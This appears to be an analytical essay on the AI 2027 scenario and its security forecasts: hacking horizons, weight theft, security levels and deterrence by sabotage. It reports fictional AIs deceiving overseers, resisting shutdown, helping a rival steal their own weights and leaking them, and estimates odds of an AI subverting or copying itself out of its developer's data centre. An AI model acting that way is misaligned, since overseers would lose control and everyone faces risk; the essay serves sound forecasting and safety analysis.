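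In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. The original edition by Kokotajlo and colleagues rates Agent-4 as equal to 200 top human experts working for a month, and more likely than not able to break into some of the servers it runs on and control what its overseers see. It has little need to, because giving Agent-5 Agent-4's goals looks much like the safety research it is supposed to be doing. Agent-5 then wins the trust of the committee and the government with useful work and well-chosen evidence. Its pitch for more autonomy includes the untraceable cyberattacks on China, but the story never shows one. Hacking plays only a small part in the takeover, in which the AIs eventually kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

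Hacking matters more in the slowdown ending, where the committee votes 6–4 the other way and OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. By December 2027 both sides have very strong security and attack each other with partial success. Some of the harm comes from precautions, such as DeepCent's repeated checks of its training data for tampering. A 25% slowdown means a year's work takes 16 months, and the 40% slowdown of February 2028 means it takes 20. The American advantage grows because OpenBrain has more computing power and can assign hundreds of thousands of agents to disrupting the Chinese site, often through its suppliers and electricity supply. AI 2027 still suggests that better AI will probably favour defenders in the end.

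One reader objected that in the slowdown ending, Agent-4, a superhuman hacker that ran the company's security, should have seen the investigation coming and acted first. One author agreed that this was a good objection, but replied that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, that the committee might have decided out of its sight, and that breaking out would have been very risky. The reader was unconvinced, because cutting Agent-4's copies off from one another would take planning and testing on a network that Agent-4 was guarding. The reader's argument is stronger. Weakness at office politics might explain why Agent-4 failed to persuade the committee, but not why it would fail to notice what people were preparing on that network.

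### Why only one theft

China steals Agent-2 but never steals another model. A footnote to the May 2027 chapter explains why. Agent-3 is a file of about 10 terabytes, and OpenBrain closes enough high-speed connections that a similar theft would take more than three months. That works out at a maximum of about 1.3 megabytes a second, compared with around 100 gigabytes a second before the connections were closed. A top-priority Chinese operation might still succeed, but US intelligence is confident it would see the preparations.

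After AI 2027 was published, a commenter called it naive to think that China could steal the weights only once or twice. The commenter argued that China had determination, money and insiders who knew how the systems worked, and that it could also distil the models. One author conceded that a theft of Agent-3 or Agent-4 was very plausible and said that whether to include one had been a toss-up. The team had settled on a single theft for two main reasons. OpenBrain and the government could quickly and cheaply make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and China was only two or three months behind throughout 2027, so it had too little to gain from one.

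The second reason is stronger in combination with the first. Alone it looks weak, because two months represents a lot of research by then. But if a file takes more than three months to get out, the thief receives a model more than three months old, and a country two months behind will already have its own model that is as good.

The argument therefore depends on how long the transfer takes, and another participant disagreed on that point. This reviewer, who had commented on the draft before release but was not an author, found it vaguely plausible that OpenBrain could reach SL5 by December 2027 with AI doing much of the security work. But the reviewer had become less optimistic about limits on outgoing data, because developers seemed to be moving towards smaller models with more reinforcement learning and thieves might be able to compress what they took. If thieves could shrink Agent-3 to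 a tenth of its size, the transfer would take nine days instead of three months, and the stolen model would still be well ahead of China's when it arrived.

The reviewer also thought that the security forecast had overlooked one form of distillation. A rival with a large model of its own might need to copy only what the American model had learned from reinforcement learning. The value of doing so depends on how much of a model's ability comes from that stage, which the reviewer thought could be large or small. The reviewer guessed that China would steal again, taking the results of this later training and probably a full set of weights too, though it might steal only once.

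Distillation would be hard while OpenBrain kept its best models private. But in July 2027 it releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper model distilled from Agent-3. Anyone who can buy access could then collect the model's answers, and AI 2027 does not discuss what DeepCent might do with them.

The two sides disagree less than "once" and "repeatedly" suggest. OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very strong in December 2027, so a second theft would give China two of the three. A large operation takes months to prepare, and the scenario moves so fast that there is time for only a few. Slower progress would give China more attempts, but also give OpenBrain more time to improve its security.

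In a separate discussion, one participant defined "state-proof" security as an 80–90% chance of withstanding a top-priority Chinese effort for two years. A sceptic replied that nobody would reach even 80%, and that the measures RAND describes would not be enough. If the sceptic is right, the least realistic part of the plot is that only one theft occurs, and OpenBrain's eventual SL5 security would be mostly nominal.

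### Other objections to the China plot

Some readers doubted that China would need to steal anything. One said that Chinese labs had gone from perhaps five years behind to about three months behind in two years, and that extending this trend would put China ahead by 2026. AI 2027 bases its case for a continuing American lead on chips, giving US companies about 70% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and China 10%. If Chinese labs caught up anyway, the main motive for the theft would disappear.

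Another reader jokingly asked whether the last spy, who is caught through wiretaps, had been calling Xi Jinping from a home phone. The criticism is fair, since a competent spy would avoid the phone.

A harsher critic argued that the contest with China takes up so much of AI 2027 that readers come away wanting to win the race, whatever the authors intended. The critic cited an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance said he had read AI 2027. Asked whether the US could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. A defender replied that American officials had seen China as the main rival for over a decade, and that it was encouraging for a vice president not to dismiss a pause outright. The authors say they hope what they depict does not happen.

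## How AI 2027 calculated its hacking dates

The hacking dates in AI 2027 come from Dean's *Security Forecast*. For dates up to December 2026, he extended a trend in test scores. For 2027, when he projected a 40,000-fold rise in his main measure of hacking skill, he had no test trend to extend, so he worked from a forecast of how much AI would speed up AI research. All of his projections follow AI 2027's race ending.

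### Cybench, the starting point

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 40 tasks taken from competitions held between 2022 and 2024. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack), reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and a miscellaneous category. Each task comes with a short description and files to inspect, a server to attack, or both. The AI types commands into a computer running Kali Linux, an operating system with built-in hacking tools, reads the output and decides what to do next.

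In one task, a login page asks for a one-time password. A file supplied with the task contains the username and password, both "admin". A mistake in another file makes the page accept the value "true" in place of the correct one-time password. The AI has to notice both mistakes and combine them. Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into smaller questions, which show how far an unsuccessful attempt got.

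Cybench measured a task's difficulty by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took in the original competition. When Cybench tested eight models in 2024 without hints, the best ones solved only tasks with first solve times of 11 minutes or less, and most attempts at those tasks succeeded. First solve time was therefore a good guide to which tasks an AI would fail, and Dean used it to convert scores into hours.

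The time is a rougher guide to the amount of work involved, because competing teams often have several challenges open at once and vary in size. Dean treats it as the time taken by a top team of five.

### From a test score to a hacking horizon

Dean forecast the score of the leading company's best internal model, which he expected to be ahead of any public model. His forecast allows the model up to ten answers per task, with feedback on whether each is correct, and caps spending on computing at what a human would be paid to do the same task. Published scores from a single attempt or an unlimited budget are therefore not directly comparable with his forecast.

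He put the score at 40% in December 2024, 80% in December 2025 and 100% in December 2026. He used a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flattens as it nears 100%, because benchmark scores have often followed one. On such a curve, the ratio of solved to unsolved tasks grows by the same factor every year. From 40% to 80%, that ratio rises sixfold, from 2:3 to 4:1. Another sixfold rise gives 24:1, or 96%, so the 100% looks like 38 or 39 of the 40 tasks, rounded up. The curve passes 85%, the story's figure for early 2026, about ten weeks into that year.

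Dean then converted scores into the hacking horizon, the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Because real hacking often lacks the clear goals of competition puzzles, he assumed that an AI able to solve nearly all puzzles of a given length would solve only about half of real tasks of that length. Competition puzzles also always have a solution, whereas he assumed that a team attacking a real target would typically try about five approaches before one worked, so he divided the time by five. The longest Cybench task took 25 hours, so a score of 100% becomes a horizon of 5 hours.

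The division by five is a guess, and the reason for it could even support the opposite adjustment. Suppose a real task takes a team 25 hours because it tries five approaches of five hours each. No single approach takes longer than five hours, so an AI that can solve 25-hour puzzles should be able to do the task. The division makes more sense as a general allowance for real targets being harder than puzzles, but then nothing supports the number five specifically.

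Dividing by five explains an apparent contradiction. Kokotajlo and colleagues equated a score of 85% with matching top teams on four-hour tasks, while the supplement pairs 80% with a horizon of 50 minutes. Five times 50 minutes is 4 hours and 10 minutes, so the four-hour figure seems to be puzzle time before the division. Anyone checking the forecast against a later test needs to know which scale a figure uses, because the division reduces the 2024 limit from 11 minutes to about two.

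### A 40,000-fold rise in one year

These are Dean's figures for OpenBrain. The last two columns give top-hacker-equivalents, the number of human experts the AI could replace if the experts had 8 or 200 hours.

| Date | Cybench score | Hacking horizon | AI R&D progress multiplier | Hackers replaced, 8 hours | Hackers replaced, 200 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 | Under 1 | Under 1 |
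| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 | 1 | Under 1 |
| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 | 3 | Under 1 |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5 | 15 | Under 1 |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25 | 250 | 10 |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 |

Cybench can't measure a horizon above five hours because it has no harder tasks. Anthropic's Mythos has since become the first model to complete all 40 of its tasks, according to Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape*. For 2027, Dean switched to the AI R&D progress multiplier, which he assumed to be highly correlated with hacking skill. The assumption has some basis, since an AI that makes research 25 times as fast must be an excellent programmer, and excellent programmers have many of the skills hacking requires. But a correlation isn't enough to work out how long a hacking horizon, in hours, corresponds to a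 multiplier of 25.

Dean doesn't give a formula, but in each four-month step of 2027, OpenBrain's horizon grows roughly as the multiplier raised to the power 1.7, so doubling the multiplier slightly more than triples the horizon. The multiplier rises 500-fold over the year, which implies that the horizon grows about 39,000-fold.

The earlier figures don't fit that power. During 2026, when the horizon still depends on Cybench scores, the multiplier rises by about half while the horizon grows sixfold, so the horizon grows as roughly the fourth power of the multiplier. DeepCent's figures for 2027 don't follow any steady power. The link between research speed and hacking skill therefore looks like a judgment rather than a relationship found in data.

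Assuming instead that the horizon kept growing sixfold a year, Dean's rate for 2026, shows how much depends on faster AI research.

| Hacking horizon | Date in Dean's forecast | Date at sixfold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | April 2027 | November 2027 |
| 400 hours | August 2027 | Mid-2029 |
| 3,000 hours | October 2027 | Mid-2030 |
| 200,000 hours | December 2027 | Late 2032 |

The slower column may not be the better forecast, because hacking skill should grow faster if AI speeds up research as much as the story supposes. But all of the difference between the columns comes from that assumption. Dean has the horizon doubling about every two weeks in the last four months of 2027, compared with every four or five months in 2026. A 200,000-hour task would take five people 20 years if each worked 2,000 hours a year, so nobody could check the figure by timing humans on one.

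### Where the multiplier comes from

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement to the story, assumes that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. It defines this as an AI that does the coding part of AI research as well as the best human, but much faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers. It then estimates how fast research would go at that point and at later milestones.

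AI 2027 gives the superhuman coder a multiplier of only 5, even though it estimates that coding would be about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run, interpret the results and decide what to try next. The next milestone, an AI that can do the whole job of the best human researcher, has a multiplier of 25, based mainly on surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. The last two milestones have multipliers of 250 and 2,000. A note added in December 2025 says the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgment because there was too little evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

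AI 2027 gives a much wider range of plausible dates than its story suggests. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median forecast for superintelligence is April 2028, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to after 2100. In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, four months before the median. The hacking forecast depends heavily on the last months of 2027. If research speed stopped rising in August, Dean's method would give a horizon of 400 hours, one five-hundredth of his December figure.

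The supplements also give different multipliers for December. The security supplement gives 1,000. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement on computing power, gives an average of 2,000 for the last three months of 2027, which matches Kokotajlo and Lifland's figure for superintelligence. With an exponent of 1.7, a multiplier of 2,000 would give a horizon of about 650,000 hours instead of 200,000. Either would put the AI far beyond any human team, so the difference matters little to the story.

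The 2027 figures are more useful for relating hacking ability to research speed than for predicting dates. They imply that an AI that makes research five times as fast will have a hacking horizon of about a day, whenever it arrives. If that speed-up comes later, the hacking dates move later too. *AI Futures Model: Dec 2025 Update* (AI Futures, 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model had, largely because the team assumed smaller research speed-ups beforehand. Dean's method would then have given later dates for superhuman hacking as well, even without new evidence about hacking. The team moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026, which by the same logic would make the hacking dates earlier.

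### From hours to hackers

Dean introduced top-hacker-equivalents to make the horizon easier to picture. In August 2027 the horizon is 400 hours for a team of five, or 2,000 person-hours. That equals 250 hackers each working an 8-hour day, or 10 hackers each working 200 hours. Dean calls 200 hours a work week in one place and a month in another, but it is closer to a month, at 25 eight-hour working days.

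The hacking horizon uses a 50% success rate, while top-hacker-equivalents use 95%. Dean's conversion doesn't adjust for this difference. An AI that succeeds half the time on 400-hour tasks will reach 95% only on shorter ones. If, hypothetically, those were a tenth as long, the AI would replace 25 hackers for a day instead of 250.

The conversion also treats people and time as interchangeable. Five people working for ten weeks work as many hours as 250 people working for a day, but the larger group can't necessarily do the same job. An intruder who has to get through one system before seeing the next can't do both steps at once. Dean recognised that a bigger team has less time for steps that must be done in order, and that the people added later are less able than the first. He also expected some advantage from specialisation. He was unsure how to model these effects and assumed that they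 cancel out.

Several of the published figures don't match his own method. A horizon of 200,000 hours should give 5,000 hackers for a month, but the published figure is 6,000. In April 2027, DeepCent's 10-hour horizon should give 6 hackers for a day, but the table has 15, the same as for OpenBrain. In December, DeepCent's 4,000-hour horizon should give 2,500 hackers for a day and 100 for a month, but both published figures are twice that. These errors are small compared with the uncertainty in the horizon itself, but the April one understates the American lead, because it makes the two companies look equal when OpenBrain's horizon is more than twice as long.

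### What the security specialists expected

Some of Dean's estimates draw on anonymous polls at two AI security workshops. At the first, in Berkeley in November 2024, 27 of 30 participants answered. The second, held online in January 2025, had ten participants and a 90% response rate.

In the November poll, 21 of the 27 (78%) agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading model's weights from a US company before 2030. Four were neutral and two disagreed. The 78% is the share who agreed, not the probability they gave the theft, since someone who thought it 55% likely and someone who thought it 99% likely could both have agreed. Even if the 27 were a random sample of security specialists, the share agreeing across the profession could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 89%. They weren't a random sample, since people who attend a workshop on AI security probably worry about it more than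 most.

Seventeen of the 27 poll respondents agreed that no company would reach SL5 for its weights unless the government helped and the law required or strongly encouraged it. The poll also asked whether reaching SL5 would take less than six months if AI security became the government's top defence priority, with a budget of more than $100 billion. Six thought it would and 15 disagreed.

The January poll asked for probabilities. Dean used the answers as starting points and often moved away from them.

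| Question | Poll answer | What Dean's forecast assumes |
|---|---|---|
| If a state steals US weights in 2027, will the US government find out in under a month? | 46.9% | It finds out within four weeks |
| If it learns that China stole an AI scoring 100% on Cybench, will it urgently raise security to SL5 within six months? | 32.8% | SL5 takes about 12 months |
| Will the Stargate computing cluster, or one of similar size, reach SL5 before 2028? | 41.5% | The leading US project does, around the end of 2027 |
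| Will a US government project with 200 top researchers include a spy or someone under coercion? | 51.0% | One remains until August 2027 |
| Will a similar Chinese project? | 31.7% | The last one goes in May 2027 |

The first answer matters most to the plot because the American retaliation and the tighter security both depend on discovering the theft. The specialists thought it slightly more likely than not that the government would fail to find out within a month. Dean raised the estimated chance of discovery because he expected the government to be watching AI companies more closely by then. In the story, OpenBrain's monitoring detects the transfer while it is happening.

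### Security levels and spies

Dean gave the two companies these security levels, with 0 for a company that couldn't reliably stop even amateurs.

| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| DeepCent, weights | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

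He put the security of model weights at labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in late 2024, partly because he assumed that about 1,000 employees at each lab worked with the weights every day. He thought Google might already be at level 3. He expected little improvement in 2025 because the Chinese company DeepSeek was giving away models nearly as good as the best American ones, so a rival would have gained little from a theft. In 2026, models that speed up research give OpenBrain more to protect, and it restricts the fast connections out of its data centres.

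DeepCent overtakes OpenBrain in early 2027 because it has government help, is gathering its work at one site and fears American sabotage. After publication, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the story has China tightening security in early 2027, slightly later than the table does. Dean agreed but did not change the table because the difference was minor.

Secrets are harder to protect. Dean thinks a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might have been enough to steal important ones in 2024. OpenBrain improves its protection mainly by letting fewer people see them, which becomes possible once AI does most of the research. The number of employees with access to a large share of the latest secrets falls from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 by the end of 2027. The number of these employees leaking secrets to China falls from 20 to 3 and then to none.

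Dean started from a rate of 0.5%, roughly the proportion of spies among the 1,000 most important people on the Manhattan Project. The poll's 51% chance of at least one spy among 200 people implies a similar rate, about 0.36% per person, if each is equally likely to be a spy. Dean dates the last step, when OpenBrain's secrets reach level 5, to 2028 in his text but to December 2027 in his table.

### How big is the stolen file?

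In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2's weights in February 2027. The weights are about 3 terabytes in the current edition and about 2.5 in the original. The security supplement forecasts that the leading model will be 8 terabytes in December 2026 and 10 in April 2027, so the stolen file is only about a third of the size the supplement implies for February.

Part of the difference may come from how precisely the company stores each parameter. Dean assumes one byte per parameter. Kokotajlo and colleagues described the file as 5 trillion parameters at half precision, which normally means two bytes each, or 10 terabytes in total. The file would be 2.5 terabytes only if each parameter took half a byte.

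The theft would work with either file size. If each of the 25 servers sent 400 gigabytes instead of 100, at a gigabyte a second, the transfer would take about seven minutes instead of two. File size matters much more once OpenBrain relies on limiting outgoing data. For April 2027, Dean calculates that a thief would need to move 5 terabytes a month to steal a 10-terabyte file in two months, the period he uses to define the security levels. At that rate, stealing a 3-terabyte file would take 18 days.

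Dean's other figures don't all follow the two-month rule. For December 2025 he pairs a 4-terabyte file with a rate of 1 terabyte a month, so stealing it would take four months. His compute supplement also has the best model shrinking to about 2 trillion parameters by the end of 2027, or 2 terabytes at one byte each, while the security supplement has 5 terabytes. The parameter count reflects the cost of running the model, so it needn't equal the size of the file. But if the file did shrink that far, limits on outgoing data would protect it much less than the security levels imply.

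### Sabotage and loss of control

Dean also used the hacking horizon to estimate how much each country could slow the other's AI research. Respondents to the January poll estimated how far ahead American AI would have to be to gain an extra month's lead through sabotage within three months, which Dean treats as a slowdown of about a third. Their answer was a horizon 23 times as long as China's. OpenBrain's horizon is four times as long as China's in August 2027 and 50 times as long in December. Dean therefore has American attacks slowing DeepCent by 10% in August and 40% in December, while DeepCent never slows OpenBrain by more than 5%. His worked example confuses the two directions of attack, because it has Chinese attacks cutting OpenBrain's August multiplier from 27.78 to 25, a 10% loss, while his table gives 3% for Chinese attacks that month.

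The last estimates concern an AI attacking its own developer. In partial subversion, the AI takes over enough computing power to run work that nobody monitors, and people can't regain control without shutting the computers down. In full subversion it controls a whole cluster, including the means of switching it off, so that people would have to intervene physically. For OpenBrain's best model, Dean gives these chances of success at each, and at self-exfiltration (copying itself out of its site):

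| | December 2026 | April 2027 | August 2027 | December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial subversion | 1% | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Full subversion | Under 1% | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Self-exfiltration | Under 1% | 1% | 4% | 30% |

These are the chances that the AI would succeed if it tried to escape. They are compatible with the story's January 2027 tests, in which Agent-2 looks capable of surviving outside the company, because those tests measure what it could do after an escape, while the table covers the escape itself.

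Dean based the percentages on the January poll, in which respondents estimated how capable an AI would have to be to defeat the security of an SL4 data centre from inside. They put the required time horizon at 271 days for taking control of its own server and 303 days for self-exfiltration. Dean rounded both to a year of eight-hour days, or about 3,000 hours, and assumed that an AI with that horizon would have an even chance of succeeding. He then lowered the odds where security was better. DeepCent's horizon in December 2027 would imply about a 50% chance of self-exfiltration, but he gave 10% because the company would be at SL5. He didn't go lower because an AI inside the data centre might notice flaws that outsiders can't see, and might be writing much of the security code itself.

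With so few respondents, one or two unusual answers could move the threshold a long way, and the published results don't show whether they are averages or medians. It is also unclear whether the respondents meant days of 24 hours. If they did, the thresholds would be about 6,500 and 7,300 hours. OpenBrain's horizon is growing so fast by then that it would pass the higher threshold only a few weeks later, but DeepCent's, at 4,000 hours, would not reach either threshold in 2027.

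## Other scenarios and security essays of 2025 and early 2026

Few other writers of this period were as specific as Dean. Most who discussed AI hacking or weight theft argued that the danger was real but did not say when it would arrive, so events up to December 2026 can test only some of their claims.

Several of these texts are narrative scenarios. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is the closest to AI 2027. In it, Steven Veld reworks the plot with three American companies in close competition. Rudolf Laine's *A History of the Future*, from February 2025, runs to 2040 and makes deliberately specific guesses. Mr Beastly found Laine's timeline very reasonable until it reached software security in 2026, and wrote *An Alternate History of the Future, 2025-2040* as a counter-scenario. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank,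 wrote a set of scenarios to show how different assumptions lead to different policy problems, and does not present any of the scenarios as a prediction.

Other texts discuss security and policy. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes what a project would need to protect its weights from a country like China. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* lists what he learned from working on that scenario. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that zero-days would become cheap and plentiful.

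| Text | Date | AI as a hacker | Model weights | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laine | February 2025 | Existing software becomes much easier to attack in 2026 | Meta and DeepSeek give theirs away, while Anthropic keeps its largest models internal | Forecast |
| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang | March 2025 | States threaten to cripple each other's AI projects, no date | No dated theft | Warning and proposal |
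| *America's Superintelligence Project* | 2025 | No date | China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading lab | Warning |
| AI Frontiers | April 2025 | No date | A top state could steal them unless security improves greatly | Warning |
| *My Takeaways From AI 2027* | 2025 | Hacking alarms people before bioweapons do | As in AI 2027 | Forecast of an order of events |
| Centre for Future Generations | Undated | In one ending, open systems fuel cyberattacks around 2029 | Open systems spread out of control | Exploration of possibilities |
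| AI Futures Project (Veld) | January 2026 | Far better than top humans by September 2027 | China steals Agent-2 by April 2027 and Agent-4 in October | One possible course |
| Schneier | April 2026 | Between about October 2025 and October 2026 | – | Forecast |

Only Veld dates both events, but he deliberately kept AI 2027's timeline, so his dates don't independently support it. Schneier gives the only independent estimate of when AI overtakes people. He wrote that this might have happened six months before he was writing or might happen six months after. He seems to have meant AIs that are superhuman at finding, exploiting and patching software flaws. That is a narrower skill than running a whole break-in, which may explain why his range falls one to two years before AI 2027's first superhuman hacker.

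### A theft that the model allows

Veld made two main changes to AI 2027. In his version, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. He kept the original timeline because changing too many things at once would have made the analysis less clear, and he expects much the same dynamics if the events happen in 2030 or 2035.

In the first theft, between January and April 2027, Chinese hackers steal Agent-2's weights, and DeepCent uses them to build a model called Deep-1. China has spies in all three American companies. Having more companies to target gives it more chances, and a model one month behind the best is nearly as valuable to steal. If each company had an 80% chance of keeping out a determined state, and the attempts were independent, the chance that all three would keep it out would be only 51%.

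The second theft has no counterpart in AI 2027. By September 2027, Agent-4 is heavily involved in OpenBrain's cybersecurity and expects people to discover its real goals soon. It could copy itself out, but it would then have little computing power, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. It decides instead to let the next Chinese theft succeed. In October the hackers take a full copy of its weights without knowing they had help, and OpenBrain never notices. Agent-4 then reaches an agreement with Deep-1, which is already running most of DeepCent's research.

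China later freezes its copies of Agent-4, but the model has already sent its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers. On 5 November, Agent-4 leaks the weights on public websites. More than a dozen governments start using the model, and some use it to hack American AI companies.

Veld links superhuman hacking and model theft, two forecasts that AI 2027 keeps largely separate, by having a superhuman hacker on the defending side make the theft possible. RAND's security levels allow for disloyal employees, but a model that runs the network's defences has more access than almost any employee and can edit the records that investigators would check. Veld also removes the early detection that much of AI 2027's plot depends on.

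Kokotajlo admitted in his comments on the scenario that it was a flaw in AI 2027's slowdown ending that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies". He thinks it would probably find some way to resist, perhaps by escaping, which concedes most of a reader's objection to that ending. In the months after the theft, a drone strike on a data centre and threats of nuclear war quickly lead to a treaty. Kokotajlo found this a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in his team's tabletop exercises.

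### Why hacking might alarm governments before bioweapons

Alexander expects AI hacking to frighten people before AI bioterrorism does. He reasons that AI was already improving especially fast at coding, that hackers need no laboratory supplies, and that there are more hackers than would-be terrorists. He presents this as his own opinion, not necessarily his co-authors'.

Schneier later made a related point in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). He argued that murderous doctors and terrorist engineers are rare because the long training that teaches people how to do harm also teaches them a professional code, and that AI gives people the ability without the training. By July 2026 he judged that most AI systems, not only the leading ones, could carry out cyberattacks automatically, though they still did better when skilled people used them. His argument applies to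 poisons and viruses as much as to hacking, so it doesn't by itself explain why hacking would come first. Alexander's point about supplies explains this, because a would-be bioterrorist with excellent advice still has to make something physical.

If AI masters cyberwarfare, Alexander expects intense pressure on governments to step in, with mixed results for safety:

- Governments would restrict open models, unless developers found a way to guarantee that nobody could train them to hack.
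- People who want to pause AI would find it harder to win the argument, because politicians would fear falling behind China's automated hackers.
- AI companies would probably stay private, but governments would treat them more like uranium miners.
- Some regulation might already exist by the time AI could help make bioweapons.

The order of these events is easier to test than a date, because it can be right even if everything happens later than AI 2027 suggests. The forecast is still about alarm rather than harm. Alexander says the scenario takes no position on whether a single bioterrorist might get lucky with modest help from an early model.

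### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that the first state to build superintelligence might use it to dominate the others, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. A rival that expects either outcome has good reason to sabotage the project first. It could secretly degrade training runs, attack the project's computers or physically damage the infrastructure. They argue that if every state knows this, none will dare to make an open bid for dominance. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the world is already approaching it.

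The threat has to be believable, which depends on how well sabotage would work. Suppose, for illustration, that China sees a 50% chance that an American project will leave it dominated. Sabotage with an 80% chance of success would cut that risk to 10%, while sabotage with a 20% chance would cut it only to 40%. If China thinks war would be as bad as domination, it should sabotage the project only if doing so raises the risk of war by less than 40 percentage points in the first case, or 10 in the second.

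The argument therefore depends on AI projects staying easier to attack than to defend. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Better algorithms and chips would also keep making AI more capable, and it is hard to see how threats of sabotage would stop that progress.

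AI 2027 does not make the assumption either. China's isolated site withstands the American cyberattacks of February 2027, and even much stronger attacks a year later slow Chinese research by only 40%. Sabotage on that scale widens the attacker's lead without making the victim stop.

Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares the proposal with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and it is unclear which step would justify an attack. States might hide data centres or misjudge what a rival's model can do. A state that is attacked can rebuild its data centres and move training elsewhere. The saboteur also risks retaliation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of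 nuclear war.

Other critics focused on single steps in the argument. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states can't observe each other's progress as reliably as the theory requires. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr assessed the proposal for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). One of the three later argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the basic threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons.

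A reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, apparently from someone who worked on the paper, proposed that states could treat thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research as a definite red line. Such a project would probably take months, and rivals could notice and disrupt it. This addresses the problem of small steps better than the problem of visibility, since a company could begin automated research in a data centre it already uses. In AI 2027, the shift to automated research happens inside OpenBrain with little outward sign.

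*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the idea six months after the original paper and restated its claim that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If so, some form of sabotage is likely whether or not anyone adopts a doctrine, and the useful question is how to make it less dangerous. This is a reasonable argument for agreeing on red lines, but it doesn't show that the threats would work.

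Weight theft complicates the theory further. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a current model if it wanted to, in which case an American lead might never become dominance. The reply under their article counted theft as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. But for anyone worried about losing control of AI, theft and sabotage have opposite results, since stealing a project's weights adds an advanced AI to the world and crippling the project removes one.

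The same reply suggested that states which value mutual vulnerability might concentrate their computing power in known places and choose not to harden it. RAND and Aschenbrenner wanted almost the opposite. A government can't easily leave a data centre open to Chinese sabotage while protecting it from Chinese theft and from criminals.

### How far labs were from state-proof security

One AI safety researcher, writing in a personal capacity in 2025, judged that the leading companies were at least several years from even a reduced version of SL5. Some of the equipment that RAND recommended did not exist yet. Researchers also used many outside software packages, much of whose code was maintained by individuals in their spare time. A company could write its own replacements, but new tools with few users tend to contain more undiscovered flaws. It would also have to hire engineers to write them,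 any of whom could be a spy.

The researcher expected the main drawback to be slower research, but did not estimate how much slower. Staff would wait for permission to run experiments, see fewer of their colleagues' results and lose access to the newest models. Safety research might suffer more than other work, because much of it consists of testing the most capable model in many ways. The researcher still thought companies should accept these drawbacks.

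Security experts disagree about how much protection is enough. Some of those RAND interviewed for its 2024 report thought SL3 would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An estimate of "several years to SL5" therefore relies on RAND's list of measures being right.

AI Frontiers compares the task to the wartime Manhattan Project, which employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak and housed many of them in closed towns. A modern equivalent would need its own servers with no outside connection, checks on the origin of every component, and background investigations that can take months or years. By one count, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, so many might never get clearance. Dean Ball, a policy researcher at George Mason University, doubted that leading engineers would accept living this way when they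 could join a startup.

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report, thought this picture too severe. He told AI Frontiers that most work at a lab doesn't require direct access to the full weights, so the harshest rules would apply only to small groups. A project needs SL5 only if it is critical to keep out the top-priority operations of the most capable states. If Nevo is right, the rules would burden staff much less than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests, though the missing equipment would still take time to develop.

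Nevo was more worried about models in use. Engineers have tested encryption for decades and know that someone can use a key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable evidence that an AI system connected to the internet won't leak its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of one OpenAI model by sending it queries. AI Frontiers also describes distillation as a way to partly reconstruct weights, which is misleading because distillation copies only a model's answers.

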